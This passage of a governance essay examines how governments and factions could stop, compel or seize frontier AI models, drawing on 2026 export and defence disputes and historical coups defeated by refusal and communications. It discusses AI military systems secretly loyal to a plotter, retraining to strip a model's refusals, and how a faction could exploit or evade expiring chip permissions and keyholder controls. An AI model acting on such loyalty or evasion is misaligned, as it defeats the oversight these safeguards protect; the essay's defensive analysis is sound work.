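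Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets export officials tell one company in confidence that it needs a licence. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing novel and uncertain. Lutnick cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners of every nationality. Export law treats the "release" of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But a user who prompts the model never sees its weights or source code, and regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on the answers. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because the regulators had already decided that potential access to a technology is not a release.

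The essay says that access to the weights themselves probably counts as a release under export law. Export law therefore most clearly covers the step that international dispersal requires. Under an order like the one in June, an American developer would need a licence to give a British or Japanese partner a readable copy of the weights. Partners would have to receive their copies before any such order, or have a treaty that guaranteed the licence.

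Very few people had to agree to the June order. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agency had reviewed it or needed to (S&P Global, 2026). A letter released by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) on 18 June called the order a significant new use of export powers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later, which left the courts little time to examine them.

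### The dispute over military use

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, the national-security version of Anthropic's Claude, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

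On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Judge Rita Lin describes these events in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

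After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. They also expected Anthropic to keep serving the armed forces for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful. Anthropic had already offered to help with the handover, so nobody found out whether the government could have enforced this demand.

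Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for criticising it in public. She also held that the law in her case covers sabotage by an adversary, not an open disagreement about contract terms.

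The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind this designation is broader. It covers the risk that any person may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had led to the exclusion. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

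The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but it cannot enforce the wider ban. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

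If the ruling stands, it will make shared control harder to sell to the US government. The National Law Review warns that the government could now designate an ordinary software company because it can cut off a customer who does not pay. Stop switches, expiring permissions and outside keyholders also make it possible to deny service. A president who disliked such controls could exclude the companies that offered them.

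The lawsuits also showed how little control Anthropic had kept over the Pentagon's copies of Claude. Once a model runs on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down, and its terms of use bind the department only by contract. The government first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation but later dropped the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A head of state therefore already has an advanced model that its maker cannot stop. The maker's only remaining influence is the refusals it trained into the model, which anyone able to retrain the model could remove.

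### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the President make a company accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before its other orders. The President can also allocate "materials, services, and facilities". Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act against Anthropic, so the dispute did not settle how far these powers apply to AI models.

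Lawyers who read the Act broadly can cite the word "services" and the President's wide discretion over what national defence requires. On this reading, the government would be ordering a product that Anthropic already sells. A narrower reading could rely on the Act's regulations, which normally let a company reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could argue that its limits on use are such terms, that a Claude retrained to drop its refusals would be a new product that it does not supply, and that forcing it to train a model to give different answers would violate its freedom of speech. These arguments seem strongest against an order to retrain a model and are weaker where the model can already do what the government wants and only a contract forbids it.

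The Act applies more easily to computing power than to model weights. Cloud companies rent out chips as a standard service, so an order to serve the government first would resemble the orders manufacturers have received for decades. A president who claimed enough of the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic rent could leave them unable to run their models at scale.

### Stopping, compelling and taking possession

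A government can exercise three quite different powers over a model.

| Power | What a head of state would gain | Use against AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the model | Nobody else can use it | Exercised in June |
| Compelling service | The company's staff run it for him | Threatened in February, not enforced |
| Taking possession | His own officials control the weights, keys and machines | No known case |

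The federal government excluded Anthropic from its contracts, which was a refusal to buy rather than any of these. The exclusion still put heavy pressure on the company, which feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

Taking possession of an AI company's property would be the hardest government action to justify in court. The Defense Production Act originally let the President requisition property, but that power lapsed in 1953. Another law from that period, now 50 U.S.C. § 3816, still lets the President take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and it is unclear whether a model or a data centre would qualify.

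A president who seized an AI company without a law authorizing it would be in the position of Harry Truman, who seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Truman's government had asked the steel companies' presidents to keep running the mills, and a government that seized an AI company would similarly depend on the company's engineers at first.

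### A check on executives and a route for a president

The June order is reassuring for anyone who mainly fears company leaders. A chief executive who tried to use a model against the country could, in one evening, lose the legal right to offer it. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objects to a supplier of critical military AI reserving control over the technology's lawful uses. This objection has democratic force because Americans elect their president but have no say in who runs Anthropic.

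But a president planning to stay in power illegally would use the same tools against a company that resisted him. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit in October that its ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Courts can correct such abuses, but slowly. Judge Lin's first injunction came 27 days after Trump's announcement, whereas the 1961 revolt in Algiers lasted about four days and the 1991 revolt in Moscow about three.

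The number of independent people who must agree to stop a model largely determines whether that power works as a check or a weapon. The June order needed approval from only one cabinet secretary, whom the president can dismiss. Congress could leave the power in place but require a judge to confirm each order within a day or two.

The Super Intelligence Force, the federal AI task force that Trump announced in October, is not independent of the president. The Washington Examiner reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it, and the president can dismiss him. The task force can coordinate agencies, but a president's announcement cannot give it powers over companies that the executive branch lacks.

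### What copies in other countries would change

The order applied to Anthropic wherever its servers were, so moving them abroad would not have kept Fable 5 running in June. Legal immunity for a foreign data centre would not have helped either, as long as an American company decided who could use the model.

A foreign organisation with its own copy of the weights, its own keys and its own chips could keep the existing model running even if the US government threatened it with penalties and cut off new chips and newer models. If decrypting the weights also required keyholders abroad, a president could not open an encrypted copy by arresting everyone at the American company, but could still use any copy already running in the United States.

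Separate copies would also weaken the lawful power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 because customers reached it only through the company and its cloud partners. If nine governments each had a working copy, all nine would have to cooperate to stop the model, and Barnett warns that states might never be able to prove to one another that they had deleted every copy. Splitting the keys among the nine governments would avoid creating nine full copies. The foreign keyholders could then keep a president from starting the model, but they could not make an American company offer it to his opponents.

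## Coups that failed because people refused to cooperate

Anthropic's own employees carried out the government's order of June 2026. A faction that wanted to run a model, not just stop it, would need many more people to obey. Non-cooperation is refusal by the people whose work a new ruler needs, such as soldiers, officials or technicians, and it has helped to end several coups within days. It requires no special chips or keys, but whether people refuse depends on what each of them expects the others to do.

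### Why people join a coup or refuse

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and used hundreds of hours of interviews to examine seven attempts in Ghana. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that he calls a coup a coordination game, because each officer has a reason to do whatever the others are doing. Backing the losing side is dangerous and few officers want to fight their colleagues, so most join the side they expect to win. Singh rejects comparing coups to battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins.

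Suppose an officer gains b by joining a coup that succeeds, loses c by joining one that fails, and neither gains nor loses anything by staying out. If he thinks the chance of success is p, joining is worthwhile when pb > (1 − p)c, or equivalently when p > c/(b + c). An officer who would lose three times as much from failure as he would gain from success should join only if he thinks the chance of success is above 75 percent.

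Plotters can lower that figure by threatening anyone who stays out. If an officer who stays out of a successful coup loses d, the officer should join when p is greater than c/(b + c + d). With b = 1, c = 3 and d = 4, the threshold is 37.5 percent. Capozza (2026) similarly argues in *When Coups Win* that undecided officers join early because the winners purge the losers. But officers may not want to serve a junta that frightens them too much.

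Plotters can also raise p, the officer's estimate of the coup's chances, by bluffing. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Tom Davidson gave an example on the podcast AXRP. The plotters call the senior commanders to a meeting, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence for agreement. A minority can win this way even if most of the army prefers the government, because officers cannot safely ask each other what they really think.

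An early refusal can matter far more than a late one. Suppose one of ten commanders starts a coup, a second will join once one has moved, a third once two have, and so on until all ten have joined. If the second commander instead waits until two others have moved, nobody follows the first and the coup stops. But the refusal has to be visible, because a commander who quietly stays in barracks may look like a supporter.

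Singh's model mostly concerns armed people in the first hours of a coup. *The Anti-Coup*, by Sharp and Jenkins, considers what happens after troops have taken the buildings. The new rulers need people to accept their right to govern, and they need administrators, judges, police and technicians to do their jobs. Soldiers who occupy a railway yard cannot run trains if the workers and managers refuse. Sharp and Jenkins argue that a coup may "die of political starvation" if people refuse both to accept the new rulers and to work for them.

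Singh gives popular opinion little weight, whereas Sharp and Jenkins want the whole of society to resist. In Singh's model, though, civilians can still affect the outcome if their resistance changes which side the soldiers expect to win.

### Berlin, 1920

On 12 March 1920, irregular units of former soldiers and civilians occupied Berlin. Their leaders, Wolfgang Kapp and General Walther von Lüttwitz, wanted to replace Germany's elected government with an authoritarian one. The army stayed neutral and the government fled, so no armed force resisted Kapp.

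Sharp and Jenkins describe how civilians resisted the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920. Berlin's workers went on strike. A call for a general strike then appeared under the names of President Friedrich Ebert and several ministers, who had not officially approved it, and the strike paralysed the city. Civil servants, including many conservatives, refused to work for Kapp, and qualified people turned down posts as ministers. The Reichsbank, Germany's central bank, refused to give him money. Kapp's daughter, who was to draft the new government's manifesto, reportedly found nobody to type it, so it missed the Sunday newspapers. On 17 March the Berlin security police demanded Kapp's resignation, and he fled to Sweden the same day.

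The refusals all happened within five days, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Despite them, Kapp's forces killed several hundred people. Today an AI model could type the manifesto and do much of the ministries' paperwork, but it could not make the Reichsbank release its money without breaking into the bank's systems.

### Moscow, 1991

The plotters of the August 1991 coup in the Soviet Union included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, and they seemed to control all the armed forces. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, called for a general strike, but few workers other than some miners joined it. The coup failed mainly because members of the armed forces refused to cooperate.

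On the second afternoon, the plotters prepared to storm the Russian parliament building, which a large crowd was protecting. Paratroopers and interior ministry troops were to surround it so that the Alpha Group, an elite KGB unit, could attack. According to Sharp and Jenkins, the head of the paratroops and the commander of the air force refused to take part. Hours before the planned attack, Alpha's commander refused as well. The next morning, the Soviet defence leadership voted to withdraw the troops from Moscow.

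Singh puts more weight on what the plotters believed. According to a review of his book in War on the Rocks, Yeltsin and his allies spread false reports that soldiers and officers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters cancelled the attack because they were almost certain their troops would disobey. If that is right, Yeltsin used the plotters' own method against them, and the real refusals made his exaggerations believable.

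### Seoul, 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024. He sent troops to parliament and to the National Election Commission. The commission's servers hold election data, so this is the closest of the three cases to a seizure of AI.

The Seoul Central District Court found in February 2026 that Yoon had agreed to a plan to secure and analyse the commission's servers and interrogate its staff, on the pretext of investigating election fraud. The Asia Business Daily's *"Seizing Parliament Is Equivalent to Treason"* summarises the judgment. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office in April 2025, found that the troops had controlled access to the commission's building, taken the phones of staff on duty and photographed the computer system. It called this a search and seizure without a warrant, according to The Asia Business Daily's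 *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*.

The troops probably did not remove the servers. According to the Dong-A Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026), the criminal court listed the "removal of its servers" among the unlawful acts. But the summary of that judgment describes securing the servers as a plan, and the Constitutional Court mentioned only the phones and the photographs.

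Two military commands had orders to go to the commission but behaved very differently. Troops from the Defense Intelligence Command arrived within six minutes of the announcement, according to The Korea Times (2024). The Dong-Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026) reports that ten of them entered the building with unloaded guns.

An officer from the Counterintelligence Command later told parliament that his commander, Yeo In-hyung, had ordered the server copied and secured, The Asia Business Daily reported. All seven members of the command's legal office objected that the search would be illegal. A senior officer allegedly beat a major who questioned the order and forced him onto a bus to the commission. When the soldiers got there, they stalled by eating instant noodles at a convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024). They withdrew after parliament voted to end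 martial law.

One possible reason for the difference is that the government had broken up and reorganised the counterintelligence service after a 2018 scandal over martial law plans. Bizhankook's *Why did the Counterintelligence Command and the Intelligence Command take such different paths* suggests that the service's officers had learned that no president would protect them if they took sides in politics. In the model, this means they had a higher estimate of c, what they would lose by backing the losing side.

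Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes other refusals that night.

| Who refused | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel who controlled Seoul's airspace | Let the troops' helicopters through | Refused three times because nobody gave a clear purpose |
| Colonel leading troops towards parliament | Bring the lawmakers out | Told his troops not to cross the bridge to parliament |
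| Legal director of the Army's 1st Corps | Set up a joint operations room with the police | Reported that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
| Deputy head of the intelligence service | Help to arrest politicians | Did not carry out the order |

The colonel in charge of the airspace delayed the helicopters by about 40 minutes. Enough lawmakers reached the chamber to vote against martial law at 01:02, just over two and a half hours after Yoon declared it. The Constitutional Court credited the citizens who resisted and the soldiers and police who carried out their orders passively.

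Yoon's attempt was not a severe test, however. The criminal court found it too crude and poorly prepared to have been planned for long, and noted that Yoon had told the troops not to carry live ammunition. His defence minister had also kept the full plan from some commanders and only hinted at their missions, partly because he expected resistance, and they could hardly refuse a plan they did not know about. Based on the colonel's response, a good rule for AI keyholders would be to refuse any request that comes without a clear purpose.

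The events at the election commission also show why refusal protects data less well than it protects a government. Yoon needed thousands of people to cooperate for months, so a few hundred who stalled could seriously set him back. But a faction that wants to copy a model's weights may need only one small team to reach the machines, and at the commission, the soldiers eating noodles could not have stopped the ten already inside.

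Punishment may make the next refusal easier, because Korean officers now have a much clearer idea of how severely they could be punished for backing the losing side. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reports that the Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison in September 2026. UA.News' *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that Yoon received a life sentence and has appealed, with a ruling due on 26 January 2027.

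### OpenAI, 2023

At the AI company OpenAI, employees' refusal to cooperate helped the chief executive, Sam Altman, defeat the board that was supposed to check him. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. It had the authority to do this, and the staff had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

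The letter solved the employees' coordination problem, because each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign and riskier not to. Employees also had little to lose by signing, since the letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. Many had a financial motive too, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares.

Like Berlin's civil servants, the employees used their power to refuse cooperation, but they used it against the lawful authority. This wasn't a seizure, and many of them sincerely thought the board had made a mistake. Still, a plan that relies on staff to resist a chief executive could fail badly if they are loyal to him. The board or an outside keyholder would then need to be able to stop the models without the staff's help and find other people who could run them safely.

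### How typical these failures are

The coups of 1920 and 1991 are famous partly because they failed. Sharp and Jenkins chose cases in which resistance succeeded to show that it was possible, and they acknowledge that similar resistance failed elsewhere. In Myanmar, doctors, teachers, bank staff and civil servants went on strike after the 2021 coup, but they did not force the generals out.

Suppose people refused to cooperate with 40 coups and defeated ten of them. A book about only those ten would make refusal look certain to work, even though it worked only a quarter of the time.

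The historical record is also biased in the opposite direction. Capozza points out that plotters choose to act when their chances seem to justify the risk. If they expect widespread refusal, they may never try, which leaves historians little to study. The cases of Berlin, Moscow and Seoul are therefore poor evidence of how often refusal works, although they show well how it works.

### What staff could withhold from an AI cluster

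A data centre needs far fewer people than a government does. It has administrators who look after the software, technicians who replace broken parts, engineers who maintain the power and cooling, and guards. It also relies on people elsewhere, including the staff of power companies and chip makers. The table gives rough estimates of how soon these people's refusal to cooperate would affect a cluster already running a model.

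| Who refuses | What stops | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Keyholders who renew an expiring permission | Every chip that needs the permission | When it expires |
| Power company staff, by disconnecting the site | Everything, once the backup power runs out | Minutes to days |
| Administrators, by staying at home | Recovery from serious software faults | Days to weeks |
| Technicians, by staying at home | A growing share of the servers | Weeks to months |
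| Chip makers | Expansion, and later replacement | Months to years |

Meta's account of training its largest Llama 3 model suggests that a cluster would lose capacity slowly if nobody repaired it. Unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 chips, and software handled all but three without significant manual work. If each fault had instead permanently disabled an eight-chip server, the cluster would have lost 3,352 chips, or about a fifth, in 54 days. It would have lost about 2 percent in five days, the length of Kapp's coup.

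That assumption is pessimistic, since a restart clears many faults. Running a finished model is also easier than training one, because a broken server stops only the copies that use it. A power or cooling failure could shut down a whole building at any time, but neither a faction nor its opponents could count on one.

Most of a data centre's staff could not stop a coup just by going home. They would have to switch something off, which the law treats differently from refusing to work. American employees can generally resign, and the Constitution forbids forced labour except as punishment for a crime. But an employee who deletes the weights or disables servers without authority may be committing a crime, even if he believes his employer is breaking the law.

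In one of Yoon's other trials, the Seoul High Court ruled in 2026 that public officials do not have to follow unlawful or unjust instructions (The Korea Herald, *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*). This gives them some protection, but the lower court had taken a different view about the president's aides, so an official deciding at the time could not have been sure of the law.

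If permissions expired unless renewed, keyholders could refuse lawfully and quickly by declining to renew them, without breaking into or damaging anything. Staff could also have standing instructions to move key shares out of a faction's reach. Sharp and Jenkins recount that French pilots did something similar during the 1961 revolt in Algiers, when they flew two-thirds of the transport planes out of Algeria.

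A faction could try to replace people who refused. During a rail strike in 2019, the South Korean government used soldiers as substitute workers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Constitutional Court Dismisses Constitutional Complaint on Deployment of Military Substitute Workers*. An army with its own computer engineers might use them to replace staff at a data centre. The engineers would not know that cluster, but they would only have to keep it running, which takes less knowledge than improving the model.

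### When AI does the work

Tom Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a military government in Ghana gave up power because so much of society would not cooperate. He thinks that with sufficiently powerful AI, such a government might be able to do without those people. Forethought argued in 2025 that strikes might become ineffective because an AI workforce loyal to one leader could replace strikers as well as soldiers and officials. The leader could later replace his own supporters too.

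Singh's model strengthens this argument. The Moscow plotters gave up because they doubted that their troops would obey. A ruler with machine soldiers that he had tested might have no such doubt, and he would not need to bluff anyone into joining him. The machines also would not hesitate, as human officers do, for fear of losing their careers or freedom if they backed the wrong side.

Physical work is the main gap in the argument for now. Forethought describes a future in which robots can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It cites an estimate that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to run in 2025 and that mass production could bring this below $1, but adds that robots would need significant technological progress to match people at every task. Until then, a ruler needs people to repair servers, maintain power lines and make chips.

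Refusal by the workers AI depends on would often come too late to stop a coup. A regime could survive for years on the chips it already had, so chip makers could weaken it in a long contest with foreign rivals but couldn't stop a coup that took a week. Power company staff could act in time, but a site may depend on only a few control rooms, and a faction could send soldiers to each of them. The engineers who build and install the AI workforce may have the most influence, but they would lose it once the AI could do their jobs.

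AI systems could also refuse to cooperate. Forethought recommends training them to follow the law, reject requests for help with a coup, and not help anyone get round an AI company's security. It admits this is difficult, partly because the law may be unclear in a constitutional crisis. An AI system asked to help Yoon on the night of his decree would have had minutes to decide whether the decree was lawful. Yoon insisted that it was a lawful use of his powers, and the criminal court took 443 days to rule that it was not.

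The lawyers at the Counterintelligence Command also had little time, but they only had to decide whether soldiers could lawfully search the servers in that way, which was much easier than deciding whether they were witnessing a coup. AI systems could have similarly narrow rules, such as never copying model weights without the required approvals. Narrow rules are also easier to test in advance, although an insider who can retrain the model could still remove them.

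Even a model that follows its rules would refuse differently from a group of people. In Seoul, one military command stalled while another went in. Copies of a single model given the same order would probably all respond alike. If the training worked, not even ten copies would be willing to obey, but an argument that persuaded one copy would probably persuade them all. This is a good reason to follow Forethought's advice that armed forces use AI from several independent developers to build their systems.

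Refusal alone may also fail to stop a coup. Davidson warns that a coup could succeed if 10 percent of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90 percent stayed inactive. Training the 90 percent to fight back would be dangerous, because they might misjudge a lawful order and start a war on their own. It would be safer for them to refuse and immediately alert several independent keyholders, who could then decline to renew the permissions that the plotter's systems need.

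## Cutting and keeping communications during coups

A refusal to join a coup influences other people only if they hear about it, so plotters try to take over broadcasting, and often the telephones, in the first few hours. Naunihal Singh, whose coordination model explains why officers join the side they expect to win, describes the routine in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*. Plotters seize the main television or radio stations, shut down the ones they don't need, and announce, usually too early, that they have won.

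A broadcast suits this kind of bluff because each listener knows that many others are hearing the same thing. Singh doubts that social media works as well, since Twitter spreads information quickly but privately. Lawful rulers can use broadcasts too. In 1981, King Juan Carlos of Spain went on television in his military uniform and medals to oppose a coup. Singh thinks the speech defeated it.

Cutting telephone and data links makes it harder for loyal commanders to find each other and agree on a response. But plotters also have to send orders, and a complete blackout would keep them from announcing the coup, so they usually gain more by controlling a network than by destroying it.

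### Algeria, 1961

The generals who seized Algiers in April 1961 followed this routine. Their first broadcast, on 22 April, announced that the army had taken control of Algeria and the Sahara (Vaïsse, 2021, *The Algiers Putsch*). They took over every radio station and newspaper in the colony, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of case studies.

The plotters could not control what people in Algeria heard from abroad. France had about 500,000 soldiers there, and many of the conscripts owned portable transistor radios, which had gone on sale in France only five years earlier. Brazzoduro explains in *Le transistor pendant la guerre d’Algérie* that the conscripts used the radios mostly for music and news from home. On 23 April, President de Gaulle gave a speech in uniform forbidding every soldier to carry out the plotters' orders. Radio Monte-Carlo, which reached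 Algeria, repeated it every hour.

Most loyal conscripts stayed in their barracks. Other soldiers lost orders on purpose, slowed communications or set up committees to run their regiments, and some pilots pretended their aircraft had broken down. The police in Algeria, who had supported the plotters, changed sides on 25 April, and the revolt collapsed that night.

De Gaulle's information minister called this a victory of the transistors, which Brazzoduro considers an overstatement. The timing fits the minister's claim, but some commanders had refused to join before the speech. The conscripts also disliked a revolt that would keep them in Algeria, according to *Alger ne répond plus !* (Mouillé, 2016), an extract from an officer's memoirs. The speech probably made it safer for soldiers to act on views they already held. None of these accounts compares units that heard the speech with units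 that did not, so the evidence that it mattered is good but not conclusive.

Paris also needed news from Algeria. Mouillé was a captain at the Constantine headquarters of the gendarmerie, a police force within the French armed forces. He expected a revolt, so he and his commander had hidden powerful radio sets in a barracks attic ten kilometres away. They used frequencies the army did not know and told only a few operators. Mouillé writes that these sets gave the government its only reliable link with Algeria. This may be overstated, since he had an interest in saying so and also reports that the army never interfered with the gendarmerie's ordinary radios. Working radios also did not guarantee that Paris would receive reports, because gendarmerie commanders in Algiers and Oran stopped reporting while they waited to see who would win.

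### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Technicians in Czechoslovakia showed in 1968 how a network can be kept running after soldiers have occupied its main buildings, although they were resisting a foreign invasion rather than a coup. Soviet and allied troops crossed the border on the night of 20 August. Just before two in the morning, the radio began broadcasting the Communist Party leadership's statement on the invasion. After the first sentences, Karel Hoffmann, the head of state telecommunications, ordered the transmitters off. *Vysielanie Československého rozhlasu v čase od 20. augusta do 3. septembra 1968* (Jenča 1998) reports that technicians switched them back on at about five and ignored a second order. Soviet soldiers interrupted the programme at eight, but another studio in the same building was on the air within half an hour.

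Over the next few days, staff broadcast from army premises, a villa and a factory, and from 23 August the studios took turns broadcasting for 15 minutes each. In Bratislava, staff moved into a cable amplifier station. It had no aerial that could reveal its location, it had several routes to the transmitters, and only a few radio technicians knew about it.

The CIA's *Broadcasting in the Czechoslovak Crisis* (1968) counted regional programmes from at least 15 places. They continued until 29 August, when stations began to close after the Czechoslovak leaders reached an agreement in Moscow. The studios were improvised, but the signals apparently came from the regular high-powered transmitters. Soviet planners must have known where these were, but they seem not to have given their commanders a complete list of them or clear orders to occupy them. The CIA concluded that the Soviets had expected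 a cooperative government to form quickly and had no detailed plan for anything else.

Soviet jamming blocked some frequencies and missed others. The Press' *Czechs Stop Train* (1968) reports that railway workers repeatedly halted a train over three days as it carried more jamming equipment, until soldiers began moving the equipment to helicopters. The story came from the clandestine radio, which had an obvious motive for telling it. If it is true, the delay was valuable because the clandestine network lasted only nine days.

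The CIA thought the Czechoslovaks had apparently arranged the emergency network in advance, whereas Jenča denies there was any plan. Both may be partly right. The country had prepared compact transmitters for partisans in case the West invaded, so some equipment may have been ready even though the staff improvised.

Foreign monitors heard the network clearly, which is strong evidence that it survived. According to Time, President Ludvík Svoboda had to use it for official statements. Its broadcasts helped organise brief general strikes and warned people not to fight the troops, but they did not end the occupation.

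Czech judges convicted Hoffmann of sabotage for his order. RFE/RL (2003) reported a six-year sentence, while Radio Prague International's *Daily* gives four years, of which he served 25 days. The trial came more than 30 years after the order, so it would hardly have deterred anyone in 1968.

### Turkey, 2016

On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army seized the state broadcaster, TRT, for a few hours and made a newsreader announce that the armed forces had taken power. Singh thinks this was a mistake, because a general making the announcement on camera would have conveyed more confidence than an anonymous statement.

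The plotters' bigger mistake was to leave other channels open. Mobile networks kept working, and the private television station CNN Türk stayed on air. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan made a video call to one of its journalists, Hande Fırat, who held her phone up to the camera while he asked people to go out into the streets. Soldiers shut the station down only afterwards. Erdoğan needed both the mobile network and the station to reach millions of people at once.

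Large crowds came out, which is good evidence that people heard him. It is harder to say whether the call decided the outcome, because most of the armed forces never joined the coup, and police and loyal soldiers fought the plotters during the night. The coup had failed by the next day.

### Myanmar, 2021

Myanmar's army took power on 1 February 2021 and held the capital from the start. Telephone and internet connections failed in many places before dawn. Over the following days the new rulers ordered operators to block Facebook, and on 6 and 7 February they shut down nearly all internet access for about a day. They began nightly shutdowns in mid-February and cut off mobile data for most users in March.

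Having four national mobile operators with different owners gave the public in Myanmar little more protection than having one. The state owned one operator, the army's holding company and a firm owned by Vietnam's defence ministry together held 77 percent of another, and the other two belonged to Telenor of Norway and Ooredoo of Qatar. But all four had their masts and staff in Myanmar and needed licences from the same government, and two days after the coup the army put an admiral in charge of the communications ministry. Telenor objected to the shutdown orders but carried them out, and it left the country in 2022.

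Large crowds marched in Yangon despite the blackout of 6 and 7 February, and strikes spread. The coup survived mainly because the army stayed united, whereas the plotters in Algeria and Turkey led only part of an army, so the evidence that the blackouts decided the outcome is weak. A strong faction is more likely to win and also more able to cut a network, which makes it hard to tell how much cutting the network contributes to winning.

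### A blackout at an AI cluster

Keyholders in several places need a way to reach the cluster they control, but a faction that occupies the building housing it can cut the cables. The keyholders could then no longer send a stop command, but if the cluster needs permission to run that they must regularly renew, that permission would still expire.

Suppose each permission lasts 24 hours and the keyholders renew it at noon. A faction seizes the site at 18:00 on Monday and cuts all its links for three days.

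| Time | Cluster with only a stop switch | Cluster with a 24-hour permission |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12:00 | Runs normally | Keyholders renew until Tuesday 12:00 |
| Monday 18:00: faction cuts the links | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| Monday 20:00: keyholders learn of the seizure | The stop command does not arrive | Keyholders decide not to renew |
| Tuesday 12:00 | Keeps running | The permission expires and the chips stop |
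| Thursday 18:00: links return | The stop command can arrive | Chips stay off until keyholders renew |

The faction can use the first cluster for 72 hours and the second for 18. It could get almost 24 hours from the second by cutting the links just after noon. If the Stargate site at Abilene can support 1.7 million AI workers, the upper estimate given earlier, even one day there amounts to about 40 million hours of work, or roughly 20,000 years of full-time human work.

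If the licence counts operations instead of hours, as in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a faction could stretch a day's allowance over two days by running the chips at half speed, though it would get no more work done.

Unused allowance could be a bigger problem. If a chip adds each new licence to the balance on its meter, a cluster that ran at 80 percent of capacity for ten days would save up enough allowance to run for two more days at full capacity. To prevent this, keyholders would need to grant smaller allowances when usage was low, or the chips would have to discard any unused allowance.

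A faction that understood the system would keep the communication links open, because cutting them would stop its own chips within a day, while open links would let it send the keyholders reassuring reports or threats. Keyholders should therefore renew the chips' authorization only after hearing from people at the site whose identity they can check, and should refuse if they hear nothing. Staff should have to report at fixed times, because some may otherwise wait to see who wins, as the gendarmerie commanders did in Algiers and Oran.

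Keyholders also need a working connection to send their approvals. If each renewal requires approval from six of nine keyholders, a communications blackout in one country that cut off four of them would block every renewal, even for clusters abroad.

### How long a permission should last

The chips would stop in a coup, but they would also stop if a storm cut the cables or an attacker disabled the keyholders' computers. Customers who reach the model through the cut cables would lose it anyway, so stopping the chips would do additional harm only to those who could still reach it, such as a hospital with its own line to the site. If an attack hit only the keyholders, every customer would lose a model that was otherwise working. An enemy too weak to seize a cluster might therefore try to shut it down by blocking renewals.

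The table compares different intervals. It assumes that the keyholders renew each permission just as it expires, that six of nine must sign, and that each independently misses 3 percent of signings. The accident begins at a random time and blocks renewals for three days.

| Length of permission | Longest use by a faction after it cuts the links | Average shutdown in a three-day accident | Chance of a lapse in a year from absent keyholders |
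|---|---|---|---|
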